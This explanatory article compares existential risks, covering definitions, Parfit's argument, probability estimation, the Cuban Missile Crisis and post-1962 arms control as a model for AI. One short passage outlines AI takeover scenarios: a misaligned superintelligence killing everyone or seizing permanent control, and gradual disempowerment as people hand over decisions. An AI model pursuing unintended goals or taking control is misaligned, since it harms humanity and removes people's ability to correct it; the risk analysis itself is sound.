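# How nuclear war, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI are compared and ranked as existential risks

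## What makes a threat existential, and what a ranking has to compare

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. An existential risk is the chance that a given danger will cause such a catastrophe within a stated period. Nuclear war, climate change, biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence (AI) are among the most commonly proposed sources of existential risk. Because money and political attention are limited, scientists, forecasters and public bodies have tried to say which danger is worst, which is nearest and which deserves the most effort. They disagree about some of the facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things under the same name.

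### From the atomic bomb to a definition

In most old stories about the end of the world, somebody survives or the world starts again. Scientists began to treat human extinction as a practical matter only around the end of the Second World War. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of them worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they soon dismissed the idea. In June 1945 a group in Chicago warned of a costly nuclear arms race, and later that year its members founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists declared that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", with most people dying slowly from radioactive fallout.

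Fear for the environment grew at the same time, but attracted less notice at first. In the 1940s, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn wrote about soil erosion and pollution as threats to civilisation. In 1962, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* described chemical contamination, along with nuclear war, as the central problem of the age.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped such dangers into a single category in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (how badly they hit each person), and kept the word "existential" for those that are global in scope and allow no recovery. He excluded a world war with conventional weapons, moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity,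 which he placed among the disasters that humanity could recover from or find ways to live with.

The same paper includes an early ranking, in which Bostrom listed ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of how likely he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off came third. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, came fourth and engineered disease fifth. Runaway warming was last of eleven. He left biodiversity loss off the list as too unlikely, though ecological destruction came first on a separate list of ways people might survive but never regain what they had. He offered the order as a starting point for debate, which has continued since.

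### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Extinction means that no human beings are left, and extinction risk is the chance that this happens within a stated period. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives two reasons not to rank threats only by their chance of causing human extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only a premature end can count as a catastrophe. Second, some futures without extinction look about as bad. Greaves's examples include a war or pandemic after which a small remnant lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of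 the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. The term "existential catastrophe" covers these outcomes as well as extinction.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. How large the share must be is a matter of judgment. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) cites an early definition that set the threshold at 10 million deaths and a later, widely adopted one that set it at 10% of the world's population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) sets it at 25%, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to reserve the term for events without historical precedent. Even the 10% threshold excludes nearly every recorded disaster. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 5.4% of the people then alive, and COVID-19 killed a far smaller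 share.

Societal collapse refers more to the failure of institutions than to the loss of population. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. Kemp and colleagues add that the loss has to last. A collapse might or might not be permanent. Bostrom observed that the most easily mined coal, oil and ores could already be gone, which would make rebuilding harder for survivors than development was the first time. Surviving books and records would make rebuilding easier.

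In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history from happening. Parfit expected utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care less about total happiness than about science, art and justice, because the highest achievements in all of these would still lie ahead.

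Parfit's argument depends on the survivors recovering, though he did not say so. In the philosopher Toby Ord's retelling, which appears on Globaïa's web page *Existential Risks*, they rebuild civilisation after centuries of dark age. Given that recovery, a war that kills 99% of people is a global catastrophe and brings societal collapse, but it is not an existential catastrophe. The same war would be an existential catastrophe without extinction if the survivors, who would number about 80 million today, never rebuilt.

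Parfit was right about public opinion. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his comparison to a British sample, using 80% dead instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to extinction was larger. A reminder to think about the long-term consequences raised that to 50%. When the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to a very long and far better future, it reached 77%. People's answers therefore depend a good deal on whether they are thinking about the long term and how good a future they expect.

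Philosophers also have reasons to question whether extinction is far worse than other catastrophes. Greaves notes that if the value of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born, it follows naturally that extinction is enormously bad. This is much less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, or that give strong priority to reducing suffering. If we count only deaths among the living, there is little difference between Parfit's two wars, one of which kills 99% of people and the other everyone. Anyone who ranks threats takes a position on these questions, knowingly or not.

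### The worst case for each danger

In the worst nuclear war, weapons from the largest arsenals set cities on fire, and the soot rises high enough to block sunlight for years. The resulting cooling, called nuclear winter, ruins harvests worldwide, and famine kills far more people than the explosions did. The war becomes an existential catastrophe if the survivors die out or never rebuild.

The worst case for climate change is warming of 4 °C to 6 °C or more, increased by feedbacks such as methane released from thawing permafrost. In that scenario, food supplies, water supplies and governments fail at the same time in many regions, and the planet permanently supports far fewer people.

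In the worst case of biodiversity loss, the ecosystems that supply food, fertile soil and clean water decline beyond repair, and humanity's numbers and prospects permanently shrink with them.

The worst case for AI is that a superintelligence pursues goals its makers did not intend (misalignment) and kills everyone or takes permanent control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a slower route, in which people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. Humanity could then be permanently powerless but still alive, and even prosperous.

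Most rankings include engineered disease as a fifth danger. In the worst case, a pathogen released on purpose or by accident spreads widely before anyone falls ill, then kills nearly everyone it has infected.

### The quantities behind an order

A ranking of these dangers can compare how probable each is, how severe it would be, how soon it could arrive, whether its damage is reversible, how good the evidence is, and how much action would help. These criteria give different orders, as shown by three threats with invented numbers: a crop blight, a war between great powers, and a laboratory accident that would kill everybody.

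| Quantity | Blight | War | Accident | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 50% | 10% | 1% | Blight, war, accident |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 4 billion | 8 billion | Accident, war, blight |
| Expected deaths (probability × deaths) | 50 million | 400 million | 80 million | War, accident, blight |
| Earliest possible date | 2060 | Today | 2035 | War, accident, blight |
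| Chance of no recovery, if it happens | 0% | 2% | 100% | Accident, war, blight |
| Existential risk this century | 0% | 0.2% | 1% | Accident, war, blight |
| Evidence | Many past blights | A few comparable wars | No past cases | Blight, war, accident |
| Share of expected deaths that action could prevent | 90% | 5% | 50% | Blight, accident, war |
| Expected deaths that action could prevent | 45 million | 20 million | 40 million | Blight, accident, war |

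Every threat ranks first on one line and last on another. Changing a single estimate can also change the order. If the chance that humanity never recovers from the war is 20% instead of 2%, the war's existential risk becomes 2%, twice that of the accident. Nobody has seen a civilisation try to recover from the loss of half the world's people, so nobody can say with much confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

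Comparing threats by when they might arrive hides another distinction, between dangers that accumulate for as long as a condition lasts and dangers that come from going through a change once. A table with a separate column for each threat also leaves out risk factors, which may not destroy humanity themselves but make other catastrophes more likely or worse.

The usual way to combine probability and the value at stake is to multiply them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) gives the standard example, in which a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth more than the certainty of saving one. By the same arithmetic, a small chance of extinction can outweigh a near-certain lesser disaster. The public does not seem to reason this way. The median American in one of the paper's surveys put the chance of human extinction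 this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Over 90% of the Americans asked thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. But a different American sample ranked reducing it sixth out of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Americans gave a median answer of 30% when asked how likely extinction would have to be before it should be the top priority. In a separate experiment, first asking participants about a risk to a single city of a million people lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but made no detectable difference to what they wanted to prioritise. People therefore apparently do not base their priorities on the probabilities they state.

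How much action would help can overturn an order completely. On one method of accounting that Globaïa describes, harm counts only so far as somebody could prevent it, and a supervolcano therefore scores zero, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. (Food stores would presumably keep some people alive through the years of cold, so even that zero depends on what one allows as action.)

### Probabilities without past cases

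Estimating the probability of an everyday danger starts with counting. An insurer, for example, knows how many drivers crashed last year and how many did not. Some rare events also have a measured frequency. Globaïa puts the rate of impacts by objects at least 5 km across at roughly one every 20 million years, or about a 1 in 200,000 chance per century.

A judged probability expresses how confident a person is, given what that person knows, and it can exist where there is nothing to count. Bostrom used the example of the fear that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but for people who could not yet rule it out, the risk was real in the only sense they could act on. Most estimates mix judged probabilities with counted ones. Even for asteroids, the rate of impacts comes from the record, but the chance that an impact would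 kill everyone has to be judged.

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of existential catastrophe by counting past human extinctions, because there have been none. Nor can they judge how dangerous the world has been from our survival alone, since any observer lives in a world that survived. If a disaster killed everyone on 990 of 1,000 planets with intelligent life, the inhabitants of the other ten would see the same unbroken record of survival as if such disasters never happened. Bostrom therefore warned against inferring from our ancestors' long survival that they were hard to kill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that existential risks call for prevention because people cannot learn from failure, as they can with lesser risks.

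The rest is a matter of judgement, and some judgements are better than others. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%, but called this his subjective opinion. He also suspected that people overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good films, in which heroes fight back, and underestimate the likelihood of a sudden and complete end. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction. They recommend breaking a feared outcome into steps: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and recovery fails as well. Each step needs its own evidence, because strong evidence that something will go wrong is not evidence that recovery will fail.

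Two probability estimates are comparable only if they concern the same outcome. Sundaram and Mani report an estimate as high as 1 in 6 for a civilisation-threatening volcanic eruption this century. They contrast it with Ord's 1 in 10,000 to suggest that low figures can lead governments to neglect a hazard. But Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending it, so both figures could be right.

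The survivor's blind spot is worst for events that leave no witnesses. People do survive to record lesser events and near misses, meaning events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Because there has never been an all-out nuclear war, near misses are some of the most direct evidence about the risk of one.

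## The Cuban Missile Crisis: how close it came to nuclear war

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States prepared to bomb and invade the island to remove them. The two governments settled the dispute without a war, but anyone who estimates the chance of nuclear war has to judge how dangerous the crisis was. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman thinks its worst month probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war in the 66 years from 1955, which he treats as the start of nuclear deterrence.

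### Thirteen days

In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The Americans also had missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet border, while the Soviets had only a few unreliable missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In May, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to narrow the gap by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser writes in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) that Khrushchev thought the Americans could live with missiles in Cuba, since the Soviets had to live with missiles in Turkey. The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, agreed to take them because he feared an American invasion. The year before, the United States had sent about 1,200 Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs.

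An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. He had publicly warned Khrushchev in September against placing offensive weapons in Cuba, so he could hardly ignore the missiles. He gathered a group of advisers, known as ExComm, who quickly ruled out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy alone. The remaining options were a naval blockade, air strikes, or air strikes followed by an invasion. Most of the group, and at first Kennedy himself, favoured air strikes.

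According to a history by James Blight and David Welch, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of nuclear forecasting, the hawks among the advisers wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war, even if it was less likely to work. The two camps could have agreed on every probability and still chosen differently.

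Kennedy persuaded the newspapers to hold the story for six days, which gave him time to think through the consequences of an attack. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and any that survived might hit Washington or Miami. The Soviets would probably retaliate against the American missiles in Turkey or against West Berlin. On 22 October he announced a blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war. His staff had also prepared a speech saying that the air strikes had already happened.

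Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back, but work continued on the missile sites in Cuba. American strategic forces went to DEFCON-2, the alert level one step below nuclear war. Troops moved to the south-eastern United States. The military would be ready to start bombing by the following week, with an invasion to follow about a week later.

On the evening of Friday 26 October, Kennedy received a long private letter in which Khrushchev wrote about the horror of war and offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers agreed that those missiles were obsolete but opposed the trade because they feared that allies would lose faith in American promises. Kennedy thought an invasion would be almost impossible to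 explain after such an offer. He accepted both conditions but insisted on keeping his agreement on Turkey secret, and only a handful of his advisers knew of it. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

The danger lasted longer than the famous thirteen days. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days, from the arrival of the first Soviet warheads on 4 October to their departure on 1 December. American preparations to invade Cuba peaked on 15 November, when the public thought the crisis was over.

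### What neither leader controlled

On Saturday 27 October, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were looking for a way to end the crisis, a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had ordered his men not to fire without his permission. But he was ill, his deputies could not reach him, and they expected bombers to follow the spy plane. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any battery that shot down a U-2. Several of them now wanted to do so, assuming that Moscow had ordered the shootdown, but Kennedy decided to wait.

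On the same day, another U-2 got lost on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots' discipline prevented their use. The U-2 left Soviet airspace before the two groups of fighters met. Kennedy remarked that "there is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word". Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could have taken the flight for a last look before a nuclear attack.

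The best-known incident of that Saturday involved B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that had sailed for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, but the Americans did not know about the torpedoes. American destroyers found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal only a few days before, and it probably never reached the crew. B-59 had been underwater for days, its batteries were almost flat, and men were fainting in the heat.

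Accounts differ on what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, said that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo armed while the submarine was still underwater, then calmed down and surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the incident after B-59 surfaced. In his version, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, met searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft, and thought the war had started. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

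Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about the incident only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), which published his talk in English, notes that he confirmed the gunfire and the captain's shock. He described firing on the Americans only as something a commander might have done, and he left out his own part. He was also angry about press reports of the incident, which gave him a motive to play it down. None of the other witnesses was on the conning tower during the exchange, which weakens their accounts too. It seems likely that Savitsky briefly wanted to use the torpedo, but much less certain that his crew came close to firing it.

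The United States also knew almost nothing about the roughly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, short-range arms meant for use against an invading army. Its intelligence services never detected any nuclear warheads on the island. The twelve Luna rockets could each carry a two-kiloton warhead 31 miles, and Pliyev could have used them to destroy any beachhead the Marines established. On the night of Kennedy's speech, the Soviet leadership drafted an order allowing Pliyev to use these weapons against a landing. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, urged his colleagues to wait, and they instead sent an order forbidding any nuclear use.

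Pliyev's officers could probably have fired anyway, because the weapons had no locks that only Moscow could open. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that an invasion force would almost certainly have been attacked with nuclear weapons, and that the United States would have had to respond with its own. But not everyone who handled the warheads was eager to use them. Nikolai Beloborodov, the Soviet officer in charge of them, said that using the tactical ones would be "the beginning of the end".

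The United States had few options for a limited nuclear response. According to historians' reconstruction, the American war plan then in force included about 3,500 nuclear weapons with a combined yield of 6,300 megatons. Kennedy and McNamara had asked for more gradual options, but the military had barely begun to train for them. American planners expected a general war to kill hundreds of millions of people in the communist countries and tens of millions in the United States within months.

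### Management, luck or exaggeration

Some scholars, including the political scientist Graham Allison, credit the peaceful outcome largely to skilful and cautious leadership. There is good evidence for this in the conduct of both leaders. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* notes that Kennedy resisted nearly all his advisers when he chose a blockade and quiet diplomacy. It attributes his caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the failure at the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev turned his ships around, sent Pliyev the more restrictive order and accepted a deal that looked to the world like a defeat. But the two men had also got themselves into the crisis, and their caution could affect only the decisions that reached them.

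Historians such as Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), put more weight on luck. So does Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, co-written by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas. It draws on declassified documents and interviews about several close calls, and concludes that individuals often prevented nuclear use by disobeying protocol. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was lucky, because nobody had put him there to restrain its captain. According to one story, an American missile crew on Okinawa also received a launch order by mistake that night and a sceptical officer held it back, but no document has yet confirmed this. Disobedience did not always help, since Pliyev's deputies were also disobeying orders when they killed Major Anderson.

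The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that people exaggerate nuclear dangers. *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about near misses, after examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finding that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had behaved prudently. Douglas Dillon, a member of ExComm, recalled that he and some of his colleagues "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange" in 1962. But Dillon was talking about an invasion of Cuba, and he did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Better evidence that the danger is exaggerated is the number of things that still had to go wrong before a nuclear war could start. On B-59, for example, the order had to reach the torpedo officer, the crew had to obey it, the torpedo had to hit, and Kennedy had to respond with nuclear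 weapons.

Careful leadership and luck can both help explain why the crisis did not lead to war. Kennedy's restraint after the loss of the U-2 mattered because Khrushchev had already lost control of the men who fired at it. If another plane had gone down on Sunday, or if Kennedy had been less patient, war might have followed.

Glaeser thinks that asking whether the leaders were wise or lucky distracts from the institutions that put them in that position, and he identifies two causes. The first is that armies become harder to control when they leave their barracks. In peacetime, soldiers follow a distant chain of command over reliable communications. In the field, they are frightened and tired and depend more on the officers next to them, so they act more on their own judgement. Some of this independence is necessary, because an army that can act only on orders from the capital stops working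 when the telephone lines fail. It was dangerous in 1962 because both leaders were losing some control over their forces, but each believed the other still had full command of his. Each was therefore inclined to read a local officer's decision as a deliberate move by the enemy government.

The other cause was American electoral politics. Since the 1940s both parties had competed to sound tougher on communism, and Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 by accusing his opponents of losing Cuba. The Republicans had made Cuba a major issue in the congressional elections due in November 1962. McNamara told ExComm on the first day that the missiles were a domestic political problem, not a military one. Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed in private that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. After the crisis, President Kennedy hid the agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey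 even from former presidents Eisenhower and Truman.

Glaeser concludes from this that Kennedy would more likely than not have invaded if Khrushchev had held out. His evidence shows how strong the pressure was, but the conclusion is less certain. Glaeser reports that Kennedy saw that an invasion would be hard to justify after the public offer of a trade, and Kennedy had already refused to carry out one retaliation he had agreed to in advance. The argument still matters for estimating the risk of another crisis because, if Glaeser is right, armies in the field and politicians facing elections will create similar dangers again, whoever is in charge.

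### From a near miss to a yearly probability

Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen soon after the crisis that he had put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at up to 1 in 100 when writing 26 years later. The physicist James Scouras, in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), thinks either figure could be defended today. Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew about the B-59 incident, but it is unclear how much it would have changed their estimates, since they might already have allowed for such incidents. Kennedy's figure is also second-hand, and he did not say whether "war" meant a battle over Cuba or the destruction of both countries.

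Hellman explains why a near miss is useful evidence by comparing each year to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but we learn more about the odds from a coin that wobbles on its edge before falling than from one that drops flat. The supersonic airliner Concorde had near misses of this kind before its first fatal crash, in July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Its tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a tank, so investigators could have seen how such an accident would begin before it happened.

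Hellman applied this reasoning to nuclear war in 2008. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for his students, sets out the steps. He considered only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba, so he regarded the result as a lower bound.

| Step | Basis | Hellman's value | Yearly probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three cases in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% |
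| It becomes a major crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | Participants' estimates, adjusted | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three cases were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe, though another analyst might have chosen different ones. The later steps rest on judgement, and they account for the 25-fold gap between the lowest and highest results. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate of 1% because Bundy had not known about the torpedoes or the tactical weapons. If Hellman had used 1% as the bottom of the range for the third step, the lowest result would have been 0.002% a year.

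The chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is the chance of getting through each year, multiplied together. If the chance of war is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one war is about 63%. A yearly chance of 0.1% gives about a 10% chance of war over a century, and Hellman's range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year gives roughly 2% to 39%. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays constant, but it has varied in the past and probably will in the future.

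Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used a simpler method and reached a higher estimate: to the nearest power of ten, a 1% risk of nuclear war per year before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He rejected 10% a year as too high because it would leave only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war. He also ruled out 0.1% a year, which implies an expected wait of about 1,000 years before a war. If a crisis like 1962 happens every sixty years or so, the world would have to survive ten to twenty of them in that time, and he puts the chance of each one becoming a full-scale war at more than 10%.

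This argument supports its lower bound less well than its upper bound. If a crisis like 1962 happens once in sixty years and has a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war, the risk from such crises is only about 0.17% a year. That is closer to the figure Hellman rejected as too low than to the 1% he accepted. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, each would need a 60% chance of ending in war, which is higher than Kennedy's estimate. The rest of the risk would have to come from other routes to war, for which there is less evidence.

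Some of the inputs are also very rough. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that B-59 would have used its torpedo, on the grounds that one of the two officers involved wanted to. But if Ketov's account is right, Savitsky's order had not been passed down to the crew below.

Other experts disagree on the figure. In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ran from 0% to 100%, and the most common range, 1% to 9%, accounted for only 18 of them. Scouras observes that most of the experts must have been wrong, whatever the true probability was.

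Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues against putting a number on that likelihood. Too few nuclear wars have happened to calculate a frequency, and when people's judgements differ, there is no way to settle who is right. Public evidence may also make war look likelier than it is, because leaders threaten each other openly and calm things down in private. But secrecy can make war look less likely too, because classified records hide an unknown number of close calls. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the known ones are therefore only a lower bound. Brookings recommends finding the paths that lead to war and making each less attractive, without estimating their likelihood.

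That advice is sensible for a government in the middle of a crisis, but it is less helpful for deciding how much effort nuclear war deserves compared with pandemics or AI, because that decision assumes a rough probability even if nobody writes it down. Hellman's defence is that a very rough figure is enough for some purposes. He considers a risk of 1 in 100 million a year acceptable and 1 in 100 unacceptable, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still help.

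It is harder to know how far 1962 applies to the present. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the United States and Russia now have much better procedures for preventing a catastrophe, and the two governments set up a hotline soon after the crisis. In 2022, however, Hellman compared each year of the war in Ukraine to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, or about a 17% chance of nuclear war.

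### The chance of war and the chance of extinction

None of these figures is a probability of human extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark (2015) blurs the difference between nuclear war and extinction in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, where he takes guesses about the yearly chance that we wipe ourselves out, such as 1%, and concludes that humanity could expect to last about a century. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war would support that conclusion only if every nuclear war killed everyone. Scouras thinks a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but he sees no credible way for it to kill everyone, so he calls it a global catastrophic risk and not an existential one. His argument addresses extinction, but a war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt.

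The existential risk therefore also depends on the chance that humanity never recovers. With a 63% chance of full-scale war this century, the existential risk would be a little over 1% if the chance of never recovering from such a war were one in fifty, and above 30% if it were one in two. We can learn something from October 1962 about how a nuclear war might start, but almost nothing about which of those two chances is closer to the truth.

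## The agreements that followed 1962, and whether they are a model for AI

Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals and to stop most kinds of nuclear test. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Many people who want governments to control AI cite this history as proof that rivals can limit a dangerous technology once it has frightened them enough. The strength of that argument depends on what the agreements achieved and how much the crisis contributed to them.

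### What each agreement did

During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate, and Khrushchev broadcast his last ones over Radio Moscow to save time. The two governments set up the hotline in the summer of 1963. It linked teleprinters instead of telephones, because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the reader time to think. A hotline helps when a leader might mistake an accident for an attack, as Khrushchev could have done when the U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, but not when a leader means to attack. It also would not have reached the captain of B-59.

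In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could check on the others from outside their borders, for example by sampling the air for fallout, as the lost U-2 had been doing. Underground tests were harder to detect. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that seismologists could not always tell one from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors on the ground. Early in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty left underground tests out. It greatly reduced fallout but slowed weapons development much less, because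 both countries went on testing underground for decades.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade, but only nine have it today. Nine states make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and 25 would make 300. The risk would not rise in proportion, because most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each additional arsenal could also be fired by mistake.

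The nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche give the treaty only part of the credit in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it.

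The missile limits of 1972 covered launchers that satellites could count, so neither side had to let inspectors in. Both then put more warheads on each missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. Limits like these reduce risk partly by replacing guesses with counts. A government that is unsure what its rival has will tend to plan for the worst, as Panda points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026).

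### What the crisis caused

Governments were already discussing the first three of these measures before October 1962.

| Agreement | Under discussion before the crisis? | How governments check it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, in American disarmament proposals of April 1962 | Regular test messages | Deliberate attack |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, in formal talks from 1958 | Air samples and other remote sensors | Underground tests |
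| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, after Ireland raised it at the UN in 1958 | IAEA inspections | Limits on existing arsenals |
| Missile limits, 1972 | No, the United States proposed a freeze in 1964 | Satellites | Warheads per missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Inspectors on site | Long-range missiles |

The Cuban missile crisis probably did speed up the hotline and the test ban. After years of fruitless talks, negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963. But even after the crisis, while the fear was fresh, the two sides could not agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven.

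The link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. China tested its first bomb in 1964, which gave both superpowers a new reason to worry about which country would be next. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A 1946 American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body had failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

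Arsenals also grew after the crisis, from about 29,000 American and Soviet warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 worldwide in the mid-1980s. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American official soon after the crisis that his country would never be caught in such a position again, although the Soviet build-up had begun earlier. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. Deep cuts came only as the Cold War ended, and about 12,300 warheads remain.

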